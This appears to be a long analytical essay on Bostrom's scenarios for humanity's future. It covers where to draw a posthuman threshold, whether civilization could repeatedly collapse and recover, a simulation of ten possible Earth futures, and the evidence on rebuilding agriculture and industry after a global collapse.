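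A low threshold for posthumanity makes a plateau almost impossible by definition. If the only criterion were a life expectancy of 100 years, ordinary medical progress might be enough to meet it, so a civilization could stay below the threshold only if medicine stopped improving fairly soon. Almost every future in which people survive and keep learning would count as posthumanity.

A high boundary for the posthuman condition allows for long plateaus. If the criterion were a life expectancy of 50,000 years, people could live for a millennium, settle other planets and then stay at that level for a million years without leaving the human condition. Recurrent collapse would also be easier to sustain, because a civilization could rise much further before each fall without becoming posthuman.

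The rule that one criterion is enough affects the likelihood of a posthuman future as much as the probabilities of the criteria do. If, to use invented figures, each of the five specific criteria had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true at some point in the next 100,000 years, the chance that at least one would come true is about 97 per cent, and the chance that all five would is about 3 per cent. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a posthuman future was likely, because one required at least one criterion and the other required all five.

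The criteria are not independent. Uploading, for instance, could satisfy several of them together, which would bring the two results closer but would not change the direction of the effect. Under Bostrom's rule, a civilization on a plateau has to stay below every threshold, so anyone who expects a plateau must explain why the civilization would never cross one.

The open clause makes this even harder, as Bostrom's treatment of surveillance shows. He considers worldwide mind control and intensive surveillance as ways humanity could permanently give up technological development, but wonders whether such measures would change human life so much that the result would itself be posthuman. Later in the same paper, he suggests that a very stable political system, supported by much greater powers of surveillance and population control, could make a plateau last.

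Both suggestions are reasonable, but they do not fit together well. If surveillance on that scale makes a condition posthuman, then the system that would best preserve a plateau would produce posthumanity instead. If it does not, Bostrom has described a plateau that might last. The society is the same in either case, and only its classification differs. Part of the support for a claim that only extinction and posthumanity endure might therefore come from the definition of posthumanity rather than from anything that makes plateaus unstable.

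### A threshold, several scales or no boundary

The best argument for a threshold is that some differences are clearly large, even if nobody can say exactly where they begin. Laws set an age of adulthood although nothing special happens at eighteen, and the line is useful because few people would call a five-year-old an adult or a forty-year-old a child. In the same way, a world of 8 billion people who die at about 70 is plainly different from one in which trillions of people live for a thousand years. A threshold also gives forecasters something definite to disagree about, such as whether life expectancy will exceed 500 years, rather than whether life will become "very different".

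Thresholds produce strange results for cases close to them. If a population had no other posthuman feature and drifted between 0.9 and 1.1 trillion, it would keep entering and leaving the posthuman condition, though hardly anyone would notice. Each drop below one trillion would technically be a return to the human condition, but it would be very different from a catastrophe that reduced a posthuman civilization to villages.

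The alternative is to use separate scales for population, lifespan, cognition, control of experience, suffering and technology. This fits the evidence better, since these features need not change together. People might live for 600 years in a world of 300 million, or number two trillion and be as unhappy as we are. A civilization could have reached a plateau on one scale while still rising on another. Separate scales also make it much easier to describe unchanged humans living beside AI systems, because one can record constant human lifespans and rapidly advancing technology without deciding which is "the" condition of the world.

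The disadvantage of separate scales is that they do not sort futures into a few families. Six scales that can each rise, fall, cycle or level off give 4,096 combinations. Some scales are also far easier to use than others. Demographers can count births and deaths, but there is no agreed unit for psychological suffering or for control of experience.

One can also do without a boundary altogether. In 2005, Bostrom argued that enhancement would probably not divide humanity into two species. He expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who had none. If change comes that way, there may be no generation that is clearly the first to live in a posthuman condition. One could then ask how far a civilization develops, whether it levels off and how long it stays at that level.

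Without a boundary between human and posthuman conditions, however, a civilization that stops at technological maturity is on a plateau, just like one that stops at the technology of 2007. Posthumanity is then no longer a separate category, and "plateau" covers nearly every future in which people survive and development eventually ends. That may accurately describe the graph of development, but it hides the difference that made people interested in posthumanity.

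For most purposes, separate scales describe a future better than Bostrom's threshold, which is a convenient label for the result. Anyone who uses the label in an argument should check whether the conclusion holds at other thresholds. The exact figure hardly matters if a plateau looks unlikely whether the threshold is 150, 500 or 5,000 years of life, but if it looks unlikely only at 150, the argument is mainly a forecast that medicine will extend lives that far.

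## What could keep civilization collapsing and recovering

For collapse to keep recurring, something has to bring civilization down every time before it crosses the posthuman boundary, wherever one draws that boundary. If each rise and fall took 500 years, for example, the pattern would have to repeat 200 times to fill 100,000 years. Bostrom doubts that any plausible cause is that reliable.

### Local, global and endless collapse

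A single global collapse would not start an endless cycle if the rebuilt civilization lasted. A local collapse is smaller still, since one society or region fails while advanced societies elsewhere survive.

Bostrom writes that every collapse in history was local. Readers can check this against Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which traces the rise and fall of large societies from the earliest cities to modern Somalia. Kemp calls them "Goliaths" because they dominate people by force and are more fragile than they look. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that Kemp's dataset covers 300 states over five thousand years. These states became more likely to end as they aged through their first 200 years, and stayed at high risk after that.

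The end of a state is a much smaller event than a collapse, which Kemp defines as a loss of hierarchy, population density and energy use. According to Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026), 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have disappeared. Many people in those places simply came under a new government.

The Late Bronze Age collapse of the twelfth century BC is the hardest ancient case for Bostrom's claim. It brought down states across the Eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series of history essays, describes it as the closest the broader Mediterranean world came to an end of civilization. It was considerably worse than the fall of the Roman Empire in the West, though not total. Kemp and Cline's *Systemic risk and resilience* attributes it to climate change, war, rebellion and earthquakes happening together. These destroyed important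 cities, which damaged trade and state revenue and led to more rebellion, migration and war, until a network of interdependent societies failed together. But the Shang dynasty went on ruling in northern China, so the collapse was local.

European colonization led to the deaths of up to 90 per cent of the population in the Americas, Australia and Hawaii, according to an estimate in *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), a detailed summary of Kemp's book. Jehn adds that people seldom count this as a collapse because Europe was growing at the time. By Bostrom's definition it was a local collapse, since advanced societies survived elsewhere, including some that had caused it.

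Kemp's history therefore supports Bostrom's claim, so history contains no example of the kind of collapse that would have to recur. The overall trend also counts against recurrent collapse. Wismayer reports that Goliaths came back after each collapse stronger and with more sophisticated bureaucracies. Recurrent collapse requires the peaks to stop getting higher, because a civilization that rises further after each collapse will eventually leave the human band.

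The past may be a poor guide, however, because the world is now much more connected. Jehn says that arguably no state has collapsed in a lasting way since the colonial period, because other states prop up those that struggle. A lasting collapse would now take a shock to the whole system at once. Connection could therefore make collapse rarer but much larger. Suppose five isolated civilizations each spend a fifth of the time in ruins. All five would be in ruins together only about 0.03 per cent of the time, whereas a single worldwide civilization that was equally fragile would be in ruins a fifth of the time.

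Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20 to 50 per cent. The reviewer in Peace Magazine finds the book less impressive on the future than on history, and suggests that past collapses may not be a guide to the next one. According to his publisher, Penguin, Kemp thinks a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible", which would end the cycle of collapse and recovery.

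### What the cause would have to do

According to Bostrom, an unending cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that affects every advanced civilization, because a single one that escaped it could end the pattern. No advanced civilization could have a realistic chance of counteracting this cause, since otherwise one would eventually succeed. Yet the cause must never be powerful enough to kill everyone.

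He concludes that the cycle needs a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that keeps civilization within a narrow range of development. Just as a thermostat responds to temperature, this mechanism would have to respond to development, bringing civilization down when it became too advanced and letting it recover once it was simple again.

Random disasters are a much less reliable cause of repeated collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilization needs 200 years to get from its first nuclear weapons to a posthuman condition, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by war. About 13 in 100 such civilizations would become posthuman.

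"Carefully calibrated" makes the mechanism sound like more of a coincidence than it has to be. Lynx and snowshoe hare populations have boomed and crashed repeatedly for as long as fur traders have kept records, partly because lynx multiply when hares are plentiful and then eat too many of them. A cause of collapse that got stronger as civilization advanced might regulate itself in the same way, without anyone calibrating it. But people, unlike lynx, can read about the last crash and might use what they learn to prevent another.

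The cause could also vary from one collapse to the next. Exhausted soil might destroy one civilization and a war the next, so a civilization would have to solve every such problem to escape the cycle. That makes escape harder, but a longer list of dangers is also more likely to include one that kills everyone. Kemp's theory allows for different triggers. In Jehn's summary, inequality wears down a society's resilience until it cannot withstand the next shock, whether that is a drought, a war or something else. Kemp thinks people could correct this weakness by sharing wealth and power more widely, so even his theory does not make collapse inescapable.

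### Falling returns on complexity

Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) describes a cause of collapse that depends on how developed a society is. As Bostrom summarizes it, societies add officials, infrastructure, social classes, armies and colonies to secure food, energy and other resources. At some point the extra complexity no longer justifies the resources it uses, and a society that fails to scale back eventually collapses.

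The burden of maintaining a complex society would be well suited to keeping civilization collapsing and recovering. It grows as a society becomes more complex, and collapse relieves it because people no longer have to support the bureaucracy. Any society that solves its problems by adding more organization could get into this trouble, and there is no obvious reason why it would kill everyone.

The weakness of this argument for recurrent collapse is that people may be able to correct the problem. Tainter's theory predicts collapse only for societies that fail to reduce their complexity, and some succeed. Jehn gives the Byzantine Empire as an example of a state that reformed and decentralized.

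He thinks this would be much harder today, because our economy consists of networks that depend on one another. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, factories on several continents closed because they ran out of parts such as hard drives. This interdependence is a good reason to worry about our own civilization, but a weaker reason to expect every later civilization to organize its supply chains the same way, especially if its historians knew what had happened to ours.

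### Resources that partly renew

Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) argues that environmental damage contributed to many past collapses. People cut down forests, ruined soil, mismanaged water, and hunted and fished too much. Diamond says modern societies also face climate change, toxic chemicals, energy shortages and human use of all the plant growth the Earth can support.

Diamond also explains why people might fail to react to a slow decline. It is hard to see among ordinary ups and downs, so they accept in small steps a loss they would have resisted if it had come suddenly. He calls this "creeping normalcy". His examples need care, though. Wismayer reports that Diamond's account of Easter Island, in which the people destroyed their own environment and then fell into civil war, no longer stands.

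A resource can drive an endless cycle of collapse and recovery only if it is replenished while civilization is in ruins. Forests and fish stocks can recover within a few centuries if people leave them alone. Because coal and oil can't recover in that time, each civilization that depended on them would leave less for the next, and the cycle would eventually stop.

The resource also has to be one that no civilization learns to replace or conserve in time. Predictions of exhaustion have often been wrong about this. Bostrom mentions Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, one of the books that forecast mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s, but farmers raised their yields instead. They may not always manage to, but the cycle can be endless only if people fail to overcome the shortage every time.

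### Weapons that destroy states

Bostrom thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction. It could still bring down civilization. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) cites research finding that nuclear war's effect on the climate could cause a famine affecting more than five billion people.

Any civilization that learned enough physics could build nuclear weapons, if it followed a similar path to ours. But having them does not determine when a war will happen, so nuclear war has the same weakness as all random disasters as an explanation for repeated collapse. Governments can also reduce the danger. Two countries control almost all the world's nuclear weapons, as Jehn points out, so very few governments would have to change their policies.

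Weapons also tend to improve. A civilization that can build hydrogen bombs may, a century later, be able to design a disease that kills everyone. For collapse and recovery to continue, the war in each cycle would have to come after the first invention and before the second. That interval may be longer than it seems, since Bostrom thinks quarantined groups could survive a pandemic that killed 95 per cent of humanity. But the war would still have to come before the invention of any other weapon that could kill everyone.

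None of these causes meets all of Bostrom's conditions. Falling returns on complexity come closest, because they get worse with development and ease after a collapse. But to expect this cycle to last 100,000 years, one would have to believe that nobody in that time would learn to reduce complexity early enough to prevent a collapse.

### A simulation of ten futures

Blanco and colleagues simulated collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for the Earth. The futures come from *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), which was written to help astronomers imagine which signs of technology to look for on other planets. Haqq-Misra and colleagues combined different kinds of economy, government and society with different technologies, removed combinations that made no sense, and merged similar ones. They left out human extinction and did not claim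 that any of the ten futures was likely.

The simulation covers 1,000 years, one year at a time:

1. In each active year, technology rises by a fixed amount and the stock of resources falls by a fixed amount.
2. Civilization collapses if the stock runs out. It also collapses if a disaster occurs, which has a fixed chance of happening each year.
3. A collapse destroys a fixed share of technology and reduces the stock to zero.
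4. Civilization lies dormant for some decades. The stock then returns to a fixed share of its original size, and growth begins again.

One of the ten futures is called Ouroboros, after the mythical snake that eats its own tail. In it, a society short of resources and ruled by a few people repeatedly expands, collapses and recovers. The simulation starts with technology at 1 and a resource stock of 800 units. Each year technology rises by 0.0015 and the society uses 1.3 units, so the stock runs out after about 615 years. By then technology has reached 1.92, and the collapse cuts it to 1.15.

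After 70 dormant years, 35 per cent of the original stock comes back. This lasts another 215 years, so the second collapse comes around year 900. The society is active again for the last 30 years, so it is active for about 860 of the 1,000 years.

The table shows how the ten futures differ. The figures for how long stocks last follow from the baseline values that Blanco and colleagues chose.

| Future | Original stock lasts | Restored stock lasts | Dormancy after collapse | Yearly chance of disaster |
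|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 years | 50 years | 40 years | 0.3% |
| Wild West | 467 years | 47 years | 70 years | 0.1% |
| Golden Age | Forever | Forever | None | 0 |
| Living with the Land | 240 years | 24 years | 100 years | 0 |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 years | 20,000 years | 20 years | 0.05% |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 years | 400 years | 50 years | 0.5% |
| Restoration | 267 years | 53 years | 60 years | 0.1% |
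| Ouroboros | 615 years | 215 years | 70 years | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 years | 242 years | 70 years | 0 |
| Out of Eden | Forever | Forever | None | 0 |

The researchers ran each future 200 times, with small random changes to most of these values. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up nothing and face no disasters, so they never collapsed and were active 100 per cent of the time. Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs. The other seven collapsed in every run. On average, Big Brother is Watching collapsed nearly ten times per run, while Ouroboros collapsed about twice and was active 87 per cent of the time.

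Living with the Land had the lowest active time, at 38 per cent. Much of that comes from the first 240 years, before its original stock runs out. After that it is active for only 24 of every 124 years, or 19 per cent of the time, so a longer simulation would have given a lower figure.

### How sensitive the cycles are

Blanco and colleagues also varied two values for Ouroboros: the share of the resource stock that recovers after a collapse and the speed of depletion. When 15 per cent or less of the stock recovered, the civilization collapsed three times in 1,000 years. It collapsed twice when between 20 and 50 per cent recovered, and once at 60 per cent. Faster depletion combined with a low recovery share produced as many as eight collapses. The researchers conclude that modest changes in how well resources recover could alter the civilization's long-term course.

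This conclusion depends heavily on where the simulation stops. At 60 per cent, the second collapse would come around year 1,054, shortly after the simulation ends. The recovery share has no effect in the model's equations until a collapse has happened, so the higher share cannot delay the first collapse, although Blanco and colleagues write that it does so considerably. A society that used 0.4 units a year would appear to have escaped collapse, but its stock would run out in year 2,000. In most of these cases, the cycle slows but does not end.

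In the seven futures that always collapsed, the recovery share and the depletion rate generally made the most difference. Sword of Damocles was the exception, because disasters caused most of its collapses. Blanco and colleagues suggest that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as preventing existential hazards.

The simulation is not a fair test of that. Its depletion rate varies 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, and at the lowest rate the Ouroboros stock would last 8,000 years. A disaster also does no more harm in the simulation than running out of resources, because civilization recovers from both in the same way, but the main reason to fear an existential hazard is that civilization may not recover.

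### Why the simulation cannot show that cycling is permanent

Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates from the earlier study and worked out the other values from the stories of the ten futures. They say their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". The simulation can therefore show what would follow from those values, but not whether a real civilization would have them.

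The equations build in much of what Bostrom said a cycle would need. After every collapse, resources recover to the same share of the original stock. If each recovery instead restored 35 per cent of the previous stock, Ouroboros would have about half a per cent of its resources left after five collapses. The equations also rule out extinction. People cannot learn from a collapse, because technology has no effect on how fast they use resources, how often disasters happen or how well they recover. This is why the share of technology that survives a collapse made almost no difference to the results, though it would presumably matter a great deal in practice.

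Even the limit on development comes from an assumption, which is that technology grows by a fixed amount each year while a collapse destroys a fixed percentage of it. If the Ouroboros calculation is continued without random changes, technology settles into a permanent cycle between about 0.48 and 0.81, below where it started. If technology instead grew by a fixed percentage each year, any rate above about 0.24 per cent would make each peak higher than the last, and the civilization would eventually rise above any fixed limit. The world economy has been growing by roughly 3.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 20 years. Economic growth is not the same as technological growth, but this rate is far above 0.24 per cent. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that steady linear growth is a significant simplification and may miss sudden changes such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

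The equations have no posthuman boundary, so the same rules apply each year however high technology rises. The researchers describe one of the ten futures, Transhumanism, as a "post-biological civilization", and it hardly ever collapses. But each run stays in the future it started in, so a society in Ouroboros can't reach Transhumanism.

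## Whether civilization could recover from a global collapse

In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, civilization always recovers because recovery is built into the equations. Real survivors would have to stay alive, grow food without modern supplies and eventually rebuild industry. Some of these tasks are much harder than others. Humans lived without farming for most of their history, but industry has arisen only once.

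### Whether the survivors would stay alive

Luisa Rodriguez examines in an essay whether the survivors of a global collapse would die out within about a generation. By collapse she means that industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government provide almost nothing anywhere in the world for more than six months. She does not estimate how likely such a collapse is.

Even in her worst case, in which 99.99 per cent of people die, 800,000 of 8 billion would survive.

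| | Half die | 90 per cent die | 99.99 per cent die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the disaster | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter, biological weapons |
| Survivors after the shortages that follow | Millions to hundreds of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
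| Extinction within a generation | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

Most of the later deaths in the first case come from hunger and fighting. Rodriguez calculates that existing stocks of food and other goods would support billions of people for a year at most. She expects people to fight over these stocks until so few remain that the leftover supplies might last them up to a decade or more. During this "grace period", people who had never grown food could learn how. She borrows the term from Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild civilization from scratch. Her calculation assumes that people eat all the food before it spoils, so the grace period could be much shorter.

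Many survivors would already know how to farm, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if half of them died in the disaster and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming without outside supplies, more than 50 million people would still be feeding themselves.

Rodriguez also considers evidence against her view. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia. She replies that survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, plastic bottles and books. She found almost all the skills that would have saved several lost expeditions in a popular survival handbook, though cold and starving people would find the instructions much harder to follow than to look up.

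A nuclear winter would make farming harder. After a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez thinks farming would still be possible in some places, most likely in Australia and New Zealand, and that the cold would last ten years at most.

In one of her calculations, the chance of extinction depends heavily on how many separate groups the survivors form. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same chance for each group, the chance of losing them all would be 45 per cent.

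The calculation assumes that one group's fate does not affect another's. If a lingering disease had, say, a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her figures too low, and she worries most about all the survivors being confined to one small region.

With only 800,000 people left, groups of survivors might also be too small to sustain themselves genetically. If everyone lived in bands of ten, each band would be too small, but it would have to search an area only about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez assumes a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000, whereas Torres's range goes up to 40,000. If 40,000 were needed, the survivors could form at most 20 viable groups, and only with transport or regular contact.

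Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls her work a first step, and she spent only about an hour on some of the questions about the worst case. Her conclusion is convincing for the two milder cases, in which hundreds of millions of people or more would survive in many places, but it is closer to an informed guess for the worst case.

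### How long each stage might take

Recovery would be harder if people forgot how to farm and lived by hunting and gathering, because their descendants would have to reinvent agriculture. Rodriguez examines this case in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She published it more than two years later, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

People invented farming independently in several regions within about 5,000 years of one another. The leading explanation is that farming needed the warm, stable climate that began when the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago. If so, farming is not especially hard to invent, and people would probably reinvent it after a collapse as long as the climate allowed.

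Archaeology and history give some idea of how long the later steps take. Melinda Zeder's 2011 review of early farming in the Near East found that about 2,000 years passed between the first attempts and established agriculture. A less severe setback might take less time to reverse. Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to track ancient populations, assuming that more people leave more remains. Most of the declines they found lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000.

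Wand and Hoyer (2024) studied the step from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society in 23 regional histories from Seshat, a large database of past societies. Complexity typically grew for about 2,500 years before it levelled off. The step to an industrial economy took roughly another 500 years, counting from around 1500, when the share of workers in farming began to fall in some countries. China later cut that share from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years, but it could borrow technology from industrialized countries, which the first society to recover could not do.

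These figures add up to about 5,000 years, a twentieth of Bostrom's 100,000-year horizon. However, they measure only how long each change took once it was under way, not how long it took to begin. *Homo sapiens* may have existed for 190,000 years before farming began. The time needed for industry to begin is even harder to estimate, because this has happened only once.

### Whether industry would return

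In a 2019 talk, Karim Jebari argued that the difference between how farming and industry arose should make us doubt a full recovery. Several societies developed farming independently, so we have good reason to expect it to return, but only one society industrialized without an example to follow. China and Bengal had most of the conditions usually considered necessary, such as well-funded manufacturing, and still did not industrialize. Britain's success may therefore have been luck.

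One reply is that no other society had time to industrialize independently. Farming spread slowly, so societies could still invent it for themselves thousands of years after the first farmers did, but industry reached other countries within decades. Even if every large farming society would have industrialized on its own within a few thousand years, we would probably see only one independent case.

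This weakens the argument from counting cases, but it does not explain why China failed to industrialize earlier. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and printing with type. Its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Rodriguez reports that scholars disagree about why such periods of growth ended. Some think China and Rome were ready to industrialize but had bad luck. Others think both lacked something rare that Britain had, such as cheap coal together with high wages, or a culture that rewarded invention.

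Her estimate of the average wait between the start of farming and industrialization depends heavily on this disagreement. She puts it at 10,000 years if Britain industrialized about when we should have expected, and 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She assumes the chance of industrializing is the same each year. Among farming civilizations that survived for 100,000 years, almost all would industrialize in that time under the first estimate, but about a third would not under the second.

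### What the survivors would inherit

Unlike the people who first industrialized, people rebuilding after a collapse would know that industry was possible. Anyone who had seen the wreck of an aeroplane, for example, would know that heavy machines can fly.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell gives the microscope as an example of how much time a little knowledge can save. While researching his book, he made glass in a weekend from materials that included sand, seashells and soda ash. The Romans could have made a lens and seen germs through it if anyone had told them how. People who remembered that invisible living things cause disease could avoid centuries of mistaken medicine.

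Rodriguez tries to put numbers on this advantage. She multiplies separate estimates of how each inheritance would change the speed of recovery:

| Inheritance | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

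Together they make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialization. Her best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the gain in speed comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for science, but she calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the estimated speed of recovery ranges from slightly more than half the original speed to nine times as fast. Her estimate for institutions and values also fits her worst case poorly, because people who had forgotten how to plant wheat would probably have lost their scientific habits too.

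The buildings, metal objects and books left after a collapse would also decay eventually. Rodriguez estimates that wooden structures survive for decades, brick ones sometimes for a century, and reinforced concrete for several centuries. Some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years. Books might survive for centuries in dry places. About 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

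A recovery that took more than a thousand years would therefore outlast most of these books unless people kept copying them. Readers would also need to understand the language, and most English speakers today cannot read English from a thousand years ago. Dartnell adds that modern books often explain how people make something now without describing the simpler methods that have to come first. He would like to build libraries that teach each step in order.

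People can also fail to relearn a skill from surviving objects. They mostly forgot how to build with concrete until 1824, even though the concrete Pantheon still stood in Rome. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, although they lived surrounded by sea. Small populations lose skills especially easily because most pupils end up a little worse than their teachers, and there are few pupils talented enough to make up the difference.

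Surviving knowledge is therefore a good answer to Jebari if rebuilding starts within a few generations, but a much weaker one if people first spend several thousand years as hunter-gatherers.

Rodriguez's draft puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She gets this by comparing the time needed to recover with the natural extinction rate of the genus *Homo*, using the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. With their most cautious limit for our own species, 1 in 14,000, her pessimistic range falls to between 32 and 93 per cent. In both calculations she assumes that people will recover if they survive long enough, so neither accounts for the possibility that something might make recovery impossible.

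### Fuel, heat and metal

Recovery might be harder because we have already used the fuel that was easiest to reach. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell considered whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels. His answer, as quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization From Scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

Oil is the bigger problem. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels* (Lall, 2015) reports the argument that we have already used the crude oil that was easiest to extract. Survivors could use any oil left in storage tanks that had not leaked or burned.

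Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that plenty of coal, by contrast, remains close to the surface, in China and Russia for example. Rodriguez notes that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors near such a mine could probably fuel an industrial revolution, though the coal would not help people on another continent without ships or railways.

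A later collapse might leave survivors with fewer resources for rebuilding. According to a video by A Happier World that summarizes a chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, easily accessible coal is disappearing rapidly, and 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without it. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but she is much less sure there are enough to do so many times.

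Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and is renewable, and Brazil already uses it to make a large fraction of its steel. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so a small population would have plenty of wood. As the population grew, people would need the land for food again. England faced this problem in Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns became scarce and expensive.

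Water and wind could supply electricity. A society with medieval carpentry, copper wire and a basic understanding of magnets could attach a generator to a windmill. Mirrors could focus sunlight to boil water and drive a turbine. Metal would be easier to find than it was for our ancestors, because it would still be in the ruins. Dartnell says that after 1,000 years, people could smelt the corroded frame of a Manhattan skyscraper much as they would a rich ore.

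The main difficulty is producing the concentrated heat needed to smelt metal and make glass, concrete and artificial fertilizer. Windmills do not easily provide it, and Dartnell says even modern engineers have not found a satisfactory way to power all these processes with sunlight. Solar panels require extremely pure silicon, which only an advanced industry can produce, so a society could not begin rebuilding its industry by making them.

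The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore himself, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds. His attempt showed how many other industries a simple product depends on.

Dartnell thinks the most promising approach is to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity, but he expects it to work only for a fairly small population. The approach also requires people who can build efficient turbines and engines. Such a society could be industrial but unable to grow to the size of ours, and with fewer researchers it would probably develop more slowly.

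### Lasting climate damage

When Rodriguez published her draft, she said she considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it. Her main reason was climate change. A nuclear winter might last ten years, but severe warming could last hundreds of thousands of years. If the warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity might stagnate for millennia.

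A hotter climate is a more serious objection than the shortage of oil, because it undermines the evidence that farming would return, which comes from a period with an unusually favourable climate. It would also affect every group of survivors together, so having many separate groups would offer less protection. However, the effects would be uneven, and some regions that are now too cold for crops might become suitable. Even a climate that caused widespread famine could still allow a farming society somewhere.

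### A collapse without a recovery

Bostrom wrote in his 2002 paper that a civilization that lost its technology might never be able to rebuild it if the most accessible coal, oil and minerals were gone, though surviving information could make the task easier. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on the video by A Happier World that he considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but thinks nobody can rule it out. To him, the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be worse than ours.

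One reason to take permanent collapse more seriously is that a small surviving population might never return to humanity's old numbers. Many discussions assume that it eventually would, even if only 1 per cent of humanity survived. In "Depopulation and Longtermism", Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that populations do not automatically grow as ours has in recent centuries, and that technological progress depends on having enough people. A society of a few million might never produce enough inventors to escape poverty, and poverty might keep it small.

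Survivors could become trapped in stagnation, but the trap would be permanent only if its cause affected every society and never went away. Bostrom's objection to an endless cycle of collapse applies here too, because a single society that escaped could end the stagnation for everyone. Low birth rates alone seem unlikely to be a permanent cause, since families or cultures that had more children would tend to make up a larger share of each generation wherever there was enough food. A ruined climate might be one.

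A society that survived a collapse but never recovered would belong to Bostrom's plateau family, even though few people would call a world of villages among ruined cities a plateau, because its technology would have levelled off permanently below the posthuman boundary.

Even so, such a plateau would be less secure than one with advanced technology. Its people could not deflect an asteroid or develop a vaccine against a new plague. They would also live among reminders that another way of life was possible, and in each generation someone might try to copy it. A society could remain in this state for 100,000 years, long enough to count as a lasting plateau under Bostrom's horizon. Over a longer period, its people would probably either learn to rebuild or die out.

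## Whether a recovered civilization would rebuild the hazards

A society that regained modern industry might lose it again, depending largely on whether its people also rebuilt the weapons and other technologies that could cause another collapse.

The argument that they would has three premises:

- The laws of physics will not have changed, so the same dangerous technologies will still be possible.
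- Rival societies gain an advantage over one another by building them.
- Memory of the disaster fades, so it will not restrain people for long.

The danger will return, but a second disaster need not follow. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without another nuclear attack.

### The same physics with different fuel

The premise about physics is true but proves little, because a technology can be possible for centuries without anyone building it. David Manheim makes a stronger claim in the comments on *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020), a forum post about Jebari's talk. He assumes that technologies depend on one another in a fairly fixed order, because many machines require good metal and producing good metal requires large-scale industry. He has low confidence in this, but if he is right, people who only wanted tractors and fertilizer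 would acquire much of what they would need to make weapons. German chemists began making ammonia on an industrial scale in 1913, and within a few years it was going into explosives as well as fertilizer.

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023), an EA Forum post, predicts that all future civilizations will lack almost all the fossil fuels that ours started with. This would slow them down but not rule out nuclear weapons, since the American bomb project of the 1940s got much of its electricity from dams.

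Scarce fuel could also change the order of invention. Microbiology takes much less heat and metal than a nuclear programme, so a society with good books and little coal might learn to alter microbes before it could build a reactor. It would then face a dangerous technology without the experience our governments gained from negotiating over nuclear weapons. But it might also have good vaccines before anyone could make a new disease. The dangers could therefore differ from ours without necessarily being smaller.

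### What states did after 1918 and 1945

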